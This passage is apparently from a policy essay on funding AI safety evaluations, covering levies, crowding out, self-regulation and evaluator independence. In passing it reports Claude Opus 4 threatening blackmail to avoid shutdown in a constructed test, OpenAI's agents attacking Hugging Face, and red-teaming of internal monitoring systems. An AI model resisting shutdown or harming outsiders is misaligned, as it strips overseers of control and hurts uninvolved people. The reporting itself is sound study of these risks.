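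The AI Security Institute has more to lose from this dependence because it tests the companies' own products. It says its staff have priority access to top models, but while Britain relies on voluntary commitments, a developer could end that access after an embarrassing result. Even if the institute spent another £120 million on tests, it would still need permission to run them on an unreleased model, unless Parliament gave it the legal right to do so.

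Funders and companies can also become uncomfortably close. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a senior role at Anthropic while chairing ARIA, a public research agency that backs the Alignment Project. The House of Commons science committee objected to his plan to remain chair of a body that invests taxpayers' money in AI research. His role at Anthropic covers international affairs, and he welcomed the biosecurity lab on the company's behalf.

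### Sending the bill to developers

Taxpayers may reasonably ask why they should pay to study risks that profitable companies create. One way around this objection is a levy, where the public body chooses and pays for the work and developers reimburse it through a compulsory charge.

Suppose Britain wanted to recover £60 million a year, roughly the AI Security Institute's current budget, from three developers with British sales of £3 billion, £2 billion and £1 billion. A 1 percent levy on those sales would raise that amount, with the developers paying £30 million, £20 million and £10 million. If a fourth developer entered the market with sales of £1.5 billion, the government could cut the rate to 0.8 percent. The newcomer would pay £12 million and the others would pay less. The levy would make late entrants contribute to tests they could otherwise use for free, which a contract among existing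 developers can't easily do.

The government could instead keep the rate at 1 percent, which would raise £75 million. That would make sense if the cost of testing grew with the industry, but it could give the institute more money than it needed. New York's levy is based on the oversight office's costs, which it divides among large developers. Thomas's proposed levy on spending on computing power is closer to a fixed rate.

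A levy on sales would miss a developer that gives a powerful model away. A British levy on computing power could catch that developer, but foreign companies could avoid it by training their models elsewhere.

A levy could also protect a public body from political reversal if the law sent the money directly to it. An agency with its own income doesn't have to ask for a new budget each year. The legislature could still abolish the levy or redirect the money, but it would have to vote to do so rather than let a budget request fail.

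The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI safety claims still depend on tests that companies run themselves or buy from firms they have chosen. It calls for an independent clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. The clearinghouse would need an income that companies couldn't withdraw when they disliked a result. Voluntary dues wouldn't provide that, so a levy might suit it.

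A levy needs a law, so a government that wanted the work done sooner would have to pay now and recover the money later. If Britain spent £60 million a year for three years before a levy began, it could recover the £180 million over the following ten years by adding £18 million to the annual charge, ignoring interest. Developers would have a reason to lobby against this, and some might object to paying for research that began before they were founded. If Parliament never passed the levy, taxpayers would bear the whole cost, but the tests would still exist.

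## Whether private money displaces public responsibility

A fourth position is that private money will add little because others will respond by paying or doing less, which economists call crowding out. A developer may cut its own safety spending when a donor pays, and a government may delay a law or a budget increase when private groups seem to be handling the problem. Some opponents of private funding also argue that it does harm, either by freeing money for building more capable AI or by preventing the visible failures that would push a government to act.

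### What happens when a donor pays

A company that cares only about profit will spend on safety to protect its reputation and legal position, until the next dollar would earn more if spent on making its models more capable. If a donor pays for safety work that the company would have funded anyway, the company can move its own money to capabilities. The donor then gets no extra safety and may have helped the company develop capabilities slightly faster. If the work is public, every other developer that would have paid for something similar also saves money.

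The four equal developers in the earlier example, who stop once total research spending reaches $100 million, behave in the same way. If a donor gives $50 million, the developers need to add only the other $50 million, so their spending falls by $50 million and the total stays at $100 million. The donor has in effect given the developers $50 million. The same logic underlies the earlier point, shown by the economist Peter Warr in 1983, that moving money among contributors need not change the total.

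A larger gift does add something, because the developers can't cut their spending below zero. A donor can also offer to cover a share of whatever anyone spends, which lowers the price of research instead of replacing a fixed amount of it. In millions of dollars, rounded:

| What the donor does | Donor pays | Developers pay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Gives $50 million | 50 | 50 | 100 |
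| Gives $150 million | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Covers a quarter of all spending | 44 | 133 | 178 |

The $150 million gift adds only $50 million of research, because the four developers keep $100 million they would otherwise have spent. The extra research is still worth about $180 million to them together. Crowding out therefore sends much of the donor's money to companies the donor may not have meant to help, rather than destroying it.

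Covering a quarter of the cost works much better in this example, because a developer that cuts its spending also loses the donor's contribution. But a developer could relabel ordinary product work as shared research and collect the match, so the donor would need to limit the offer to spending it can easily check, such as cash paid to an outside laboratory that publishes its results.

### Why developers don't cut back dollar for dollar

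In the basic model, a developer cares only about the total amount of research, not who paid for it. Andreoni showed in his work on large economies that this assumption fits real charity badly, and he went on to study donors who also value the act of giving. Such donors won't stop just because a stranger has given. A company has a similar motive if its own contribution brings it credit with customers, recruits or regulators.

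The motive reduces crowding out only if a developer's first few million bring more credit than later ones. A fixed private return of 50 cents on the dollar raised the four developers' total to $400 million in the earlier example, but a $50 million gift would still cut their spending by the full $50 million. Suppose instead that the credit is worth 50 times the natural logarithm of a developer's own spending in millions. The four would again spend $100 million each, but a $50 million gift would cut their combined spending by only about $16 million, because each would still want its name on a substantial contribution.

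Donations can displace only what developers were already spending. The AI Safety Fund started with just over $10 million, some of it from donors. If a philanthropist gave $50 million to similar outside projects, the companies could withdraw at most about $10 million from the fund in response. They could also cut internal research, and those cuts would be harder to see.

The commercial argument is therefore strongest for work that resembles what developers already do, such as training current models to refuse harmful requests. It is weaker for an untried audit method or for maintaining old versions of a test, since developers have little reason to pay for either. If a developer would probably produce something similar within a few months, a donor's money is better spent elsewhere.

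### Whether preventing failures delays a law

The other argument against private money is that it can reduce the pressure on governments to act. Visible failures make companies, voters and officials worry about AI, which leads to more safety work and tighter rules. As failures become rarer, the worry fades and the effort declines. A donor who pays to prevent small failures may therefore only replace work that those failures would have prompted, and leave AI no safer. The donor could make things worse if the small failures would have led to a law that also prevented large ones.

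Recent events give the thermostat comparison some support. Hindustan Times' *Why does Bill Gates want AI laws?* reports that calls for government intervention grew after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. But unlike a thermostat, which responds smoothly, governments may react late, too weakly or too strongly.

The argument also has exceptions that even its supporters accept. It doesn't apply to research with little effect on today's failures, such as ambitious attempts to align far more capable systems or methods for verifying that countries comply with a treaty. It supports funding political advocacy, so that a workable bill is ready when an accident gets officials' attention. And it stops applying once AI systems can do irreversible damage, because the first clear warning might be the catastrophe itself.

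The main objection to letting failures happen is that they hurt people, including outsiders such as Hugging Face, which had no part in OpenAI's test. A donor who withholds money in the hope that an accident will lead to a law accepts harm to strangers, and the law may never come. The July accident had not led to a federal law by early December, and President Trump has dismissed calls for new AI laws as a "hoax". A second accident might change his mind, or it might lead to a hasty law that covers the wrong models.

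This argument also does not apply to most shared groundwork. Tests and incident reports make failures visible, ideally before they do much damage, whereas a filter prevents failures that people would otherwise see. A donor who wants governments to notice the risks should therefore want more tests. This works only if the results are published, because officials cannot react to a problem that a developer finds and fixes privately. Donors can reduce the chance of private fixes by requiring grantees to publish at least a summary of their findings.

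### Donations to public colleges

The best numbers on whether private gifts reduce public spending come from American higher education. States and private donors both fund public colleges, so economists can examine whether legislatures spend less when donors give more. Becker and Lindsay (1994) studied this question in *Does the Government Free Ride?*, and later researchers have returned to it.

*Government Free Riding in the Public Provision of Higher Education* used data on more than 1,000 public colleges and universities to estimate that each extra dollar of private giving reduced state funding by 83 cents, so a $1 million gift left a college only $170,000 better off. The reduction was smaller at research universities that grant doctorates (71 cents) than at master's-level and two-year colleges (around 87 cents). The study also gives estimates of 45 cents for the 1960s and $1.07 for the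 1980s. The 1980s estimate implies that a gift left a college with less money than it would have had without the gift.

A companion study, *Private Giving Crowding Government Funding in Public Higher Education*, put the displacement at only 43 cents for each dollar given. On that estimate, the same $1 million gift would leave the college $570,000 better off. The gap between the estimates is a good reason not to rely on either exact figure, but both imply that states took back a large part of what donors gave.

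These effects are hard to estimate because cause can run in both directions. If a state cuts a college's budget and the college responds with a fundraising campaign, gifts will rise as state funding falls, even though the gifts did not cause the cut. The companion study addressed this with an instrumental variable, something that affects how much donors give but has no other connection to state funding. Its result is reliable only if there is in fact no other connection.

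Research on the opposite effect, whether public money displaces private giving, shows how much the method can affect the results. Payne's review *Does Government Funding Change Behavior?* found that most early studies detected no fall in private donations when charities received government grants. Early work also suggested that federal grants made states spend more of their own money. Economists called this the flypaper effect because the money seemed to stick where it landed. Later research mostly attributes this apparent effect to a failure to separate cause from effect.

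Displacement is harder to measure in AI safety than in higher education. A state that spends heavily on colleges can cut that budget when gifts arrive, but the American testing body's budget is already so small that Congress has little to cut. Private money would more likely displace public money by keeping Congress from increasing that budget, and no budget document records an increase that never happened.

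Britain shows that a government can attract private money and raise its own spending at the same time. The Treasury gave the AI Security Institute more money in October 2026, after OpenAI joined the Alignment Project. But nobody knows what Britain would have spent without the companies, and security worries were raising the budget that year anyway.

Privately funded projects can also encourage public effort by showing officials that an approach works, as Cybench and the EvalEval Coalition's format for test results did.

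### How voluntary steps can weaken demand for a law

Funding is only part of public responsibility. A government could keep its spending steady and still postpone a mandate because companies seem to be behaving well, and the companies may intend the delay.

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled how private action could displace public regulation. People who want a law passed have to organise, gather evidence and lobby. Companies can discourage them by voluntarily doing enough that the campaign is no longer worth the effort.

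Suppose a safety law would be worth $100 million to the public, and winning it would cost campaigners $30 million. The campaign is worth running because the net gain is $70 million. Now suppose the companies voluntarily take steps worth $75 million to the public. A law would add only $25 million, which is less than the campaign would cost, so the campaigners don't pursue it. The public gets less protection than the law would have given it but, after counting the cost of the campaign, is $5 million better off. That advantage depends on the companies keeping their word. If they drop the voluntary steps two years later, the campaigners have to start from nothing.

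Maxwell and colleagues also found evidence that the threat of regulation led firms to release less toxic chemical waste. They used rising membership in conservation groups as a sign of that threat. The finding suggests that firms act voluntarily partly because they might otherwise be forced to, so a government that ruled out AI legislation might reduce what developers are willing to pay. It doesn't show that the cuts in toxic waste prevented any law.

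Delay is a drawback even when a law eventually passes. Egorov and Harstad's *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (2017) models how companies, activists and regulators respond to one another over time. In the model, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. A delay of a year or two may not matter much in a slow-moving industry, but in AI it could cover several generations of models.

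The most direct evidence that voluntary steps weaken support for a law comes from environmental policy. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments on how voters, activists and government officials react to companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

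Activists and officials should be harder to impress than the average voter, so their reaction is striking. The result about whole industries also matters for AI. A single company's grant to a university would probably have little effect on the demand for a law, but six of the largest companies back the White House Accord, and the planned Standards Authority could eventually have as many members. If the pattern holds for AI, broad participation would both increase funding for shared groundwork and make a mandate less likely.

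The pattern may not carry over fully. The experiments measured what people wanted after learning about a voluntary programme, not what legislatures did. They also concerned companies restraining their own behaviour, whereas a company that pays for a virology test hasn't promised to act on the score. Other experiments have found that news of a change in corporate practice can increase support for legislation, depending on people's politics. A company's decision to act may persuade some people that the problem is serious enough to need a law.

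#### Opinion polls on AI

Polls suggest that many people distrust AI companies' promises, which should make voluntary steps less persuasive. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, which advocates regulation, found that American voters preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62 percent to 24 percent. They preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by a similar margin. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* found that 43 percent of Americans surveyed thought the rules AI companies had proposed for themselves were mainly designed to benefit the companies, while only 9 percent thought they were mainly designed to protect the public.

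Opinion elsewhere is less uniform. In a survey experiment, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries to judge regulatory options that differed on several features at once. On average, respondents favoured government over private authority. But Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by technology firms, and respondents in India and South Africa had no significant preference.

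These results show which kind of authority people prefer, but not whether private spending changes their minds about a law. The closest thing to a displacement effect is in the AI Policy Institute's poll, where support for banning local data centres fell from 57 percent to 38 percent when the poll offered safety standards as an alternative. The milder measure reduced support for the harsher one, although the poll's main finding was that voters wanted required safeguards rather than a ban or no regulation. To test for displacement properly, researchers would tell half of a sample about the AI Safety Fund or the Accord, tell the other half nothing, and then ask everyone whether Congress should require independent testing. This survey would be cheap to run and should include legislative staff as well as voters.

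### The critics of self-regulation

Several critics argued in September 2026 that the industry shouldn't police itself, whoever pays. Amodei's first essay on slowing AI development had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf (2026) replied in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Without that enforcement, he argued, industry eventually captures the people meant to monitor it.

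He also thought private-sector salaries would undermine the plan. Anthropic was advertising entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he expected evaluators earning a fifth of what the company's employees did to end up applying for jobs there. Matching those salaries would require money from funders who were deeply invested in Anthropic. A competitive public salary would avoid both problems, but governments have struggled to offer one.

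Karpf thinks the government can act without waiting for a new law. He cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the agency could enforce existing rules more aggressively and hold AI companies liable for harm. Public responsibility therefore begins before the safety tests are finished. A regulator can already investigate a company that misleads its customers about safety. It would have more trouble deciding whether a new model could help someone make a virus, and it needs the shared safety work to do that.

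Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates told NBC that "no one thinks self-regulation is enough" and called on Congress to pass legislation, as Reuters' *Bill Gates joins calls for AI safeguards, including legislation* (2026) also reported. He wants monitoring to be mandatory in AI development and said safeguards wouldn't seriously slow the industry. Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, criticised the labs' self-policing at a conference in Amsterdam, according to Stan. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a policy group, has set out minimum conditions for a federal law and insists that no arrangement of private assurers can replace the government's authority.

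These critics mainly object to private control. Most of their objections wouldn't apply if a company paid for a test that a public agency chose, ran and published. Their warning matters more for the Standards Authority, whose founders plan to write the standards as well as pay for them. If Congress treated that body as a reason to do nothing, private money would have displaced public responsibility, as the critics fear.

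### Developers that ask for legislation

Some developers that pay for safety work also ask governments to regulate them, which suggests that keeping a law away isn't their only aim. Anthropic helped found the AI Safety Fund and also supported the transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the company had focused on transparency because the risks weren't yet clear enough for precise rules. In June 2026 it asked for more, including mandatory outside tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Amodei cited the company's experience with its model Claude Mythos Preview, which had shown that frontier models pose real risks to infrastructure and national security.

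Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five elements for a law and described what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily. One element is mandatory testing, which government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) gives the details of the other four:

| What the law would require | What Anthropic does voluntarily |
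|---|---|
| Assess the risks of training and using models internally, as well as of releasing them | Has begun to assess internal training and use |
| Admit embedded evaluators | Already works with some |
| Wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones | Plans to try a 14-day wait |
| Allow training or use to be blocked if capabilities outrun safeguards | Delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks |

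A voluntary step can fall far short of what the company taking it thinks is needed. Anthropic's waiting period is fourteen days, less than a quarter of the shortest wait that Amodei wants in law. A longer wait would slow Anthropic's research while its competitors carried on, and a law that applied to everyone would remove most of that disadvantage.

Amodei also sees limits to private action, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He welcomed the White House Accord but warned that a single company could endanger the public by abandoning its promises. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes letting companies escape liability for harm merely because they complied with the rules.

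Critics doubt both the proposals and the motives behind them. Karpf had already argued that Amodei supports regulation only when it gives Anthropic an advantage, since the rules would require rivals to adopt practices that Anthropic already has. Mowshowitz agrees with much of the November essay but doubts that risk reports and audits would have much force, because a company could follow the wording of such a law without taking it seriously. He adds that the labs haven't given embedded evaluators all the access they promised. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, said in response to the essay that "blog posts are nice. Laws are better", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

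A self-interested proposal can still be a good one. Anthropic's requests became stricter while it was paying for safety work, which is evidence against the strongest version of the displacement argument, that private payment always reduces pressure for a law. But Anthropic is only one company, and legislators may not react to its voluntary steps as Amodei hopes. An official who dislikes regulation could cite Anthropic's evaluators as proof that the market is working.

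So far, American opponents of new AI laws have mostly given other reasons. Trump and others argue that strict rules would weaken the American industry and help China catch up. If these concerns are holding back federal legislation, donors wouldn't bring it closer by refusing to pay for tests. They would only leave Congress with fewer tests to choose from if it later decided to legislate.

Private safety work can also make a law easier to write, though it may shape that law in ways the public wouldn't choose. Congressman Sam Liccardo plans a bill under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would identify the industry's best safety practices for each kind of risk and decide which models meet them. The center would raise its standards as practices improved. Developers of qualifying models would be protected from liability under state law for that kind of risk.

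Congress could pass such a law without designing any tests, and the law would give developers a reason to match the safest of their competitors. But if no developer did much about a particular risk, the best practice would be weak, and meeting it would still bring legal protection. ARI and Amodei both oppose giving companies such protection just for complying. The bill could also limit what donors can achieve. A foundation could pay for a much better test, but under a standard based on existing industry practice, that test might not count until a developer chose to use it.

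## Whether the payer shapes the findings

In September 2026 Anthropic began paying the consulting company Accenture to examine it. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will embed evaluators in Anthropic to test its models and safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

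The announcement gives no fee for Accenture's evaluation of Anthropic. It describes two separate investments in building capacity, although The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion. Accenture's press release describes the money as investment "in AI safety", which could cover much more than examining Anthropic.

Anthropic is paying Accenture directly because it considers the work urgent, but it thinks the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources", according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The deal is not exclusive, as ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* notes, so Accenture can also work for other developers.

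Anthropic and Accenture have other business together. In December 2025 they formed a joint business group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). If Accenture earned $200 million a year from evaluation, that would be about 0.3 percent of its $70 billion revenue. It could afford to lose the contract over a harsh report, but it might be more reluctant to risk its relationship with Anthropic as a supplier.

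METR, a Californian nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, works at Anthropic on different terms and uses its own money. Anthropic announced on October 15, according to Reuters, that six METR staff had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

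Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents or practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what it removed, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

No other evaluator has as much freedom at Anthropic as METR. SecureBio, which developed the virology test, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic described all its partnerships except METR's as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights. So in October, Faculty, which Anthropic paid, had fewer rights than METR, which it didn't pay. Payment may not be the reason, since METR had been reviewing Anthropic's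 risk reports for a year and Faculty had just started. But Faculty doesn't meet Anthropic's own condition that an outside evaluator should be financially independent.

### The dispute over publication

METR's terms followed a dispute over what evaluators could publish. In September, Amodei had said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed editorial independence days later. But as late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were both privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed.

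The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to a rival. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The fear is reasonable, but the details of how a company trained a model can be both a valuable secret and the best evidence of how the model might fail, so a rule that protects trade secrets can also hide that evidence.

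Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it has already worked with control their own methods, conclusions and publications, although it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it redacts only confidential information and that evaluators can disclose major redactions. Reuters also saw a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. How much this restricts the evaluator depends largely on who decides what is confidential.

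Evaluators' rights have improved without a law requiring it. METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under nondisclosure agreements, and it asked readers of *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* not to regard that work as an audit. In early 2026 METR assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and none of the four companies had the right to approve the public report.

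### METR's donors

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, and other critics have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The American Conservative claims that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) partly funds METR. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

METR's list of funders doesn't name Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving, so it doesn't support the claim of a grant, but the list is incomplete and can't rule one out. METR says it has not accepted money from AI companies, and its *Why donate?* adds that it can't take donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. This rule is stricter than an earlier one. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that it was open to gifts from individual employees if they were not senior decision-makers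 and such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

The link to Anthropic's investors is easier to confirm. METR's funders include Schmidt Sciences and donors who follow the recommendations of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn, who provide most of that money, both invested in Anthropic. METR also lists the Pew and Packard foundations, individuals at the trading firm Jane Street, and Britain's AI Security Institute. It doesn't give amounts, so outsiders can't tell how much losing any one donor would hurt it.

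METR's fundraising shows that an evaluator can refuse developers' money and still grow. METR received about $17 million through a philanthropic initiative in 2024, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). Its *Updates* reported commitments of around $71 million over the six months to August 2026. For comparison, $1 billion over five years averages $100 million every six months, although METR may spread its commitments over more than six months.

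Few evaluators could raise that much. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay. If every evaluator had to refuse developers' money and no pooled fund replaced it, only organisations that attracted donors could do the work.

### Influence without payment

Even an evaluator that takes no money from a developer needs access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) openly discloses how this need affected what it published. Each of the four companies could leave the exercise silently at any point before it approved the use of its confidential information. METR contested fewer redactions because it wanted to keep good relationships with the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to its conclusions, and tried not to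 invite comparisons between the companies.

METR faced similar pressure when it and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers pointed out gaps. The researchers later changed some of the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings, but said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents had affected their choices.

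METR wanted another invitation rather than another fee, so moving the payment into a pool wouldn't have helped. An accountant who hopes to keep a client has much the same problem. METR also says it uses "significant free tokens", meaning processing that developers would normally charge for. This makes it more dependent on developers, who could stop supplying the tokens.

METR has reported faults despite this pressure. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood later did the same at OpenAI, and METR published accounts of both exercises.

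A developer can also influence the result before any work begins by choosing the evaluator with the gentlest methods. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI audits, took no compensation for auditing Google DeepMind and refuses cash from frontier companies and their executives, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Even without a fee, AVERI can only audit developers that agree to give it access.

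The choice of question can matter as much as the choice of evaluator. In Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, criticises a system in which companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". An outside evaluator may not solve this if the developer sets the scope. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators often get limited access, information and time. A team that spends three days with a heavily restricted model may truthfully report finding nothing dangerous, without learning what the unrestricted model can do.

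### What sponsorship does to medical studies

Medicine has the most data on how sponsors affect results. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) combined 75 papers in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence. The papers compared manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies with studies that had other sponsors.

Manufacturers' studies were 27 percent more likely than independent studies to find that a product worked, and 34 percent more likely to reach favourable overall conclusions. If half of the independent studies reached favourable conclusions, about 67 percent of the manufacturers' studies would. Their conclusions also agreed with their own results less often.

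Poor technique doesn't seem to explain the difference. The manufacturers' studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment). A company can favor its drug in a careful trial by comparing it with a weak alternative or measuring the outcome most likely to look good. It doesn't need to suppress results, as some tobacco companies did with research they funded.

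The review can't prove that sponsorship caused the whole difference, because nobody assigned sponsors at random. Manufacturers may put more money into products that already look promising. The findings on harm are also much less certain than those on benefit. The estimate for harms comes from only four papers and is compatible with sponsored studies being anywhere from 36 percent less likely to almost three times as likely to report favourable results. The strongest medical finding is therefore about benefits, while AI safety tests look mainly for harms.

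### The audit experiment in Gujarat

A better test of cause and effect comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India where many plants already had to submit annual pollution audits. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, as large AI developers will in Illinois. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator to test a different system. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups and followed them for two years.

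One group of plants kept the old system. In the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central pool, with a flat fee high enough to cover proper measurements. Engineers then returned to a random sample of the plants to repeat the auditors' readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Auditors under the old system reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine particles in chimney smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the selection of more honest auditors can't fully explain the improvement.

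Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, and the reductions came mainly from the worst polluters. If emissions followed a bell curve, a cut of that size would make an average plant cleaner than about 58 percent of plants.

The experiment changed who chose the auditor, who paid, how much they paid, and how often someone checked the work, so it can't show how much difference pooled payment makes by itself. To see why, suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest but damaging report gives an auditor a 50 percent chance of losing a client worth $2 million, for an expected cost of $1 million. A false clean report has a 5 percent chance of exposure, which would cost the auditor $10 million, so its expected cost is $0.5 million, half that of the honest report.

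| System | Expected cost of an honest bad report | Expected cost of a false clean report |
|---|---|---|
| Company chooses and pays, few checks | $1 million | $0.5 million |
| Random assignment and pooled payment, few checks | $0 | $0.5 million |
| Company chooses and pays, checks expose 20 percent of false reports | $1 million | $2 million |
| Random assignment, pooled payment and more checks | $0 | $2 million |

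Either reform would make honesty the cheaper choice here. An experiment that compared only the first and last rows would show a large improvement, but not which reform caused it. To separate the two effects, researchers would also need groups of plants that each received only one reform.

Pooled payment may also do little if the company still chooses the auditor. In the example, an auditor who filed an honest but unfavourable report would still have a 50 percent chance of losing a client worth $2 million, even if a pool paid the fee. The Gujarat evidence therefore only partly supports Anthropic's view that money should come from pooled or government sources, because the company would probably also have to give up its choice of evaluator.

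The finding about truthful reports is more relevant to AI than the finding about cleaner plants. Gujarat's regulator could punish a plant that broke the pollution limit, so an accurate report gave the plant a reason to clean up. An AI developer that receives a bad report may face no legal consequence. Checking the auditors is also harder in AI. An engineer can put a second probe in a chimney, but a second evaluation team needs access to the same version of the model under the same conditions, and enough skill to notice what the first team missed.

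### Interests of donors and governments

A donor's interests may push in the opposite direction from a developer's. Someone who gives money because AI seems dangerous may prefer researchers who find dangers. According to Transformer, a July 2025 report by Britain's AI Security Institute found that many tests of whether models scheme relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and often led to exaggerated interpretations. Sacks took the report as evidence that researchers designed such tests to grab headlines.

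It is risky to guess the direction of a bias from the payer's identity alone. A developer might gain from an alarming result that makes its product look powerful or supports rules that its rivals would find harder to follow. One well-known alarming result came from a developer, Anthropic. Its researchers gave models access to a fictional user's emails, and the company's own Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the user's affair to avoid being shut down. The researchers had set out to make the model do this and had closed off its other options.

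Donors also influence which questions researchers ask. Open Philanthropy (since renamed) argued that tests of AI capabilities were not on track to play the role people expected of them. A funder with that view will probably pay for different work from one that thinks existing tests are good enough. This influence is part of the value of having donors, but researchers may neglect a problem that no large donor finds interesting.

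General grants give researchers more freedom. According to Epoch AI's *Funders*, Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $2.74 million in March 2026 for a tracker of data centres, and $22.7 million in October for general support. Epoch can choose its own questions with the second grant, but it has a strong reason to want another like it, so unrestricted money doesn't remove the donor's influence. The donor's shares in AI companies can make this problem worse.

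Governments want growth and military strength as well as safety. Ten of them, counting the European Union as one, belong to a network of public bodies that test AI. The network, which used to have "AI Safety Institutes" in its name, is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) says that shared ways to understand AI are needed to "build trust and support confident adoption". Better tests could serve that aim honestly by showing businesses which systems deserve trust. But a minister who has promised that AI will raise productivity may prefer a reassuring result to a worrying one.

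Public bodies can also keep their results secret, as the American testing center has done recently. Many of them rely on developers for access and computing credits. If the British or American government were the sole payer, a political interest would replace the commercial one, and the government could use its next contract to reward or punish evaluators.

### Safeguards that don't need a law

Developers and evaluators could adopt most of Gujarat's changes by contract. For example, the White House Accord's six signatories could ask an independent body to draw each external auditor at random from a list of qualified firms. Even if only three firms qualified, a developer could no longer reward the most lenient one with repeat business. Banning evaluators from working for two developers at once would make random selection harder, because evaluators are scarce. Developers could instead apply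 the ban to individual staff and let a firm send a separate team to each company.

Developers could also pay through a pool. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes an AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum would convene the founding members and provide the initial money. A pool would stop a developer from cutting the pay of an evaluator that criticised it. But the Forum belongs to the developers, who all have some interest in lenient tests. They could reduce this problem by paying several years in advance and letting a board without a developer majority choose the evaluators and the questions.

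METR's publication terms, which limit redactions to a narrow list and let METR object to them in public, are worth copying. Other developers could accept the same terms, and Anthropic could extend them to Faculty. Evaluators could also describe the evidence they saw. METR did this in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), disclosing that it had read five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's report and had received answers to more than two dozen questions. It also tried to mark where its conclusions relied on confidential evidence.

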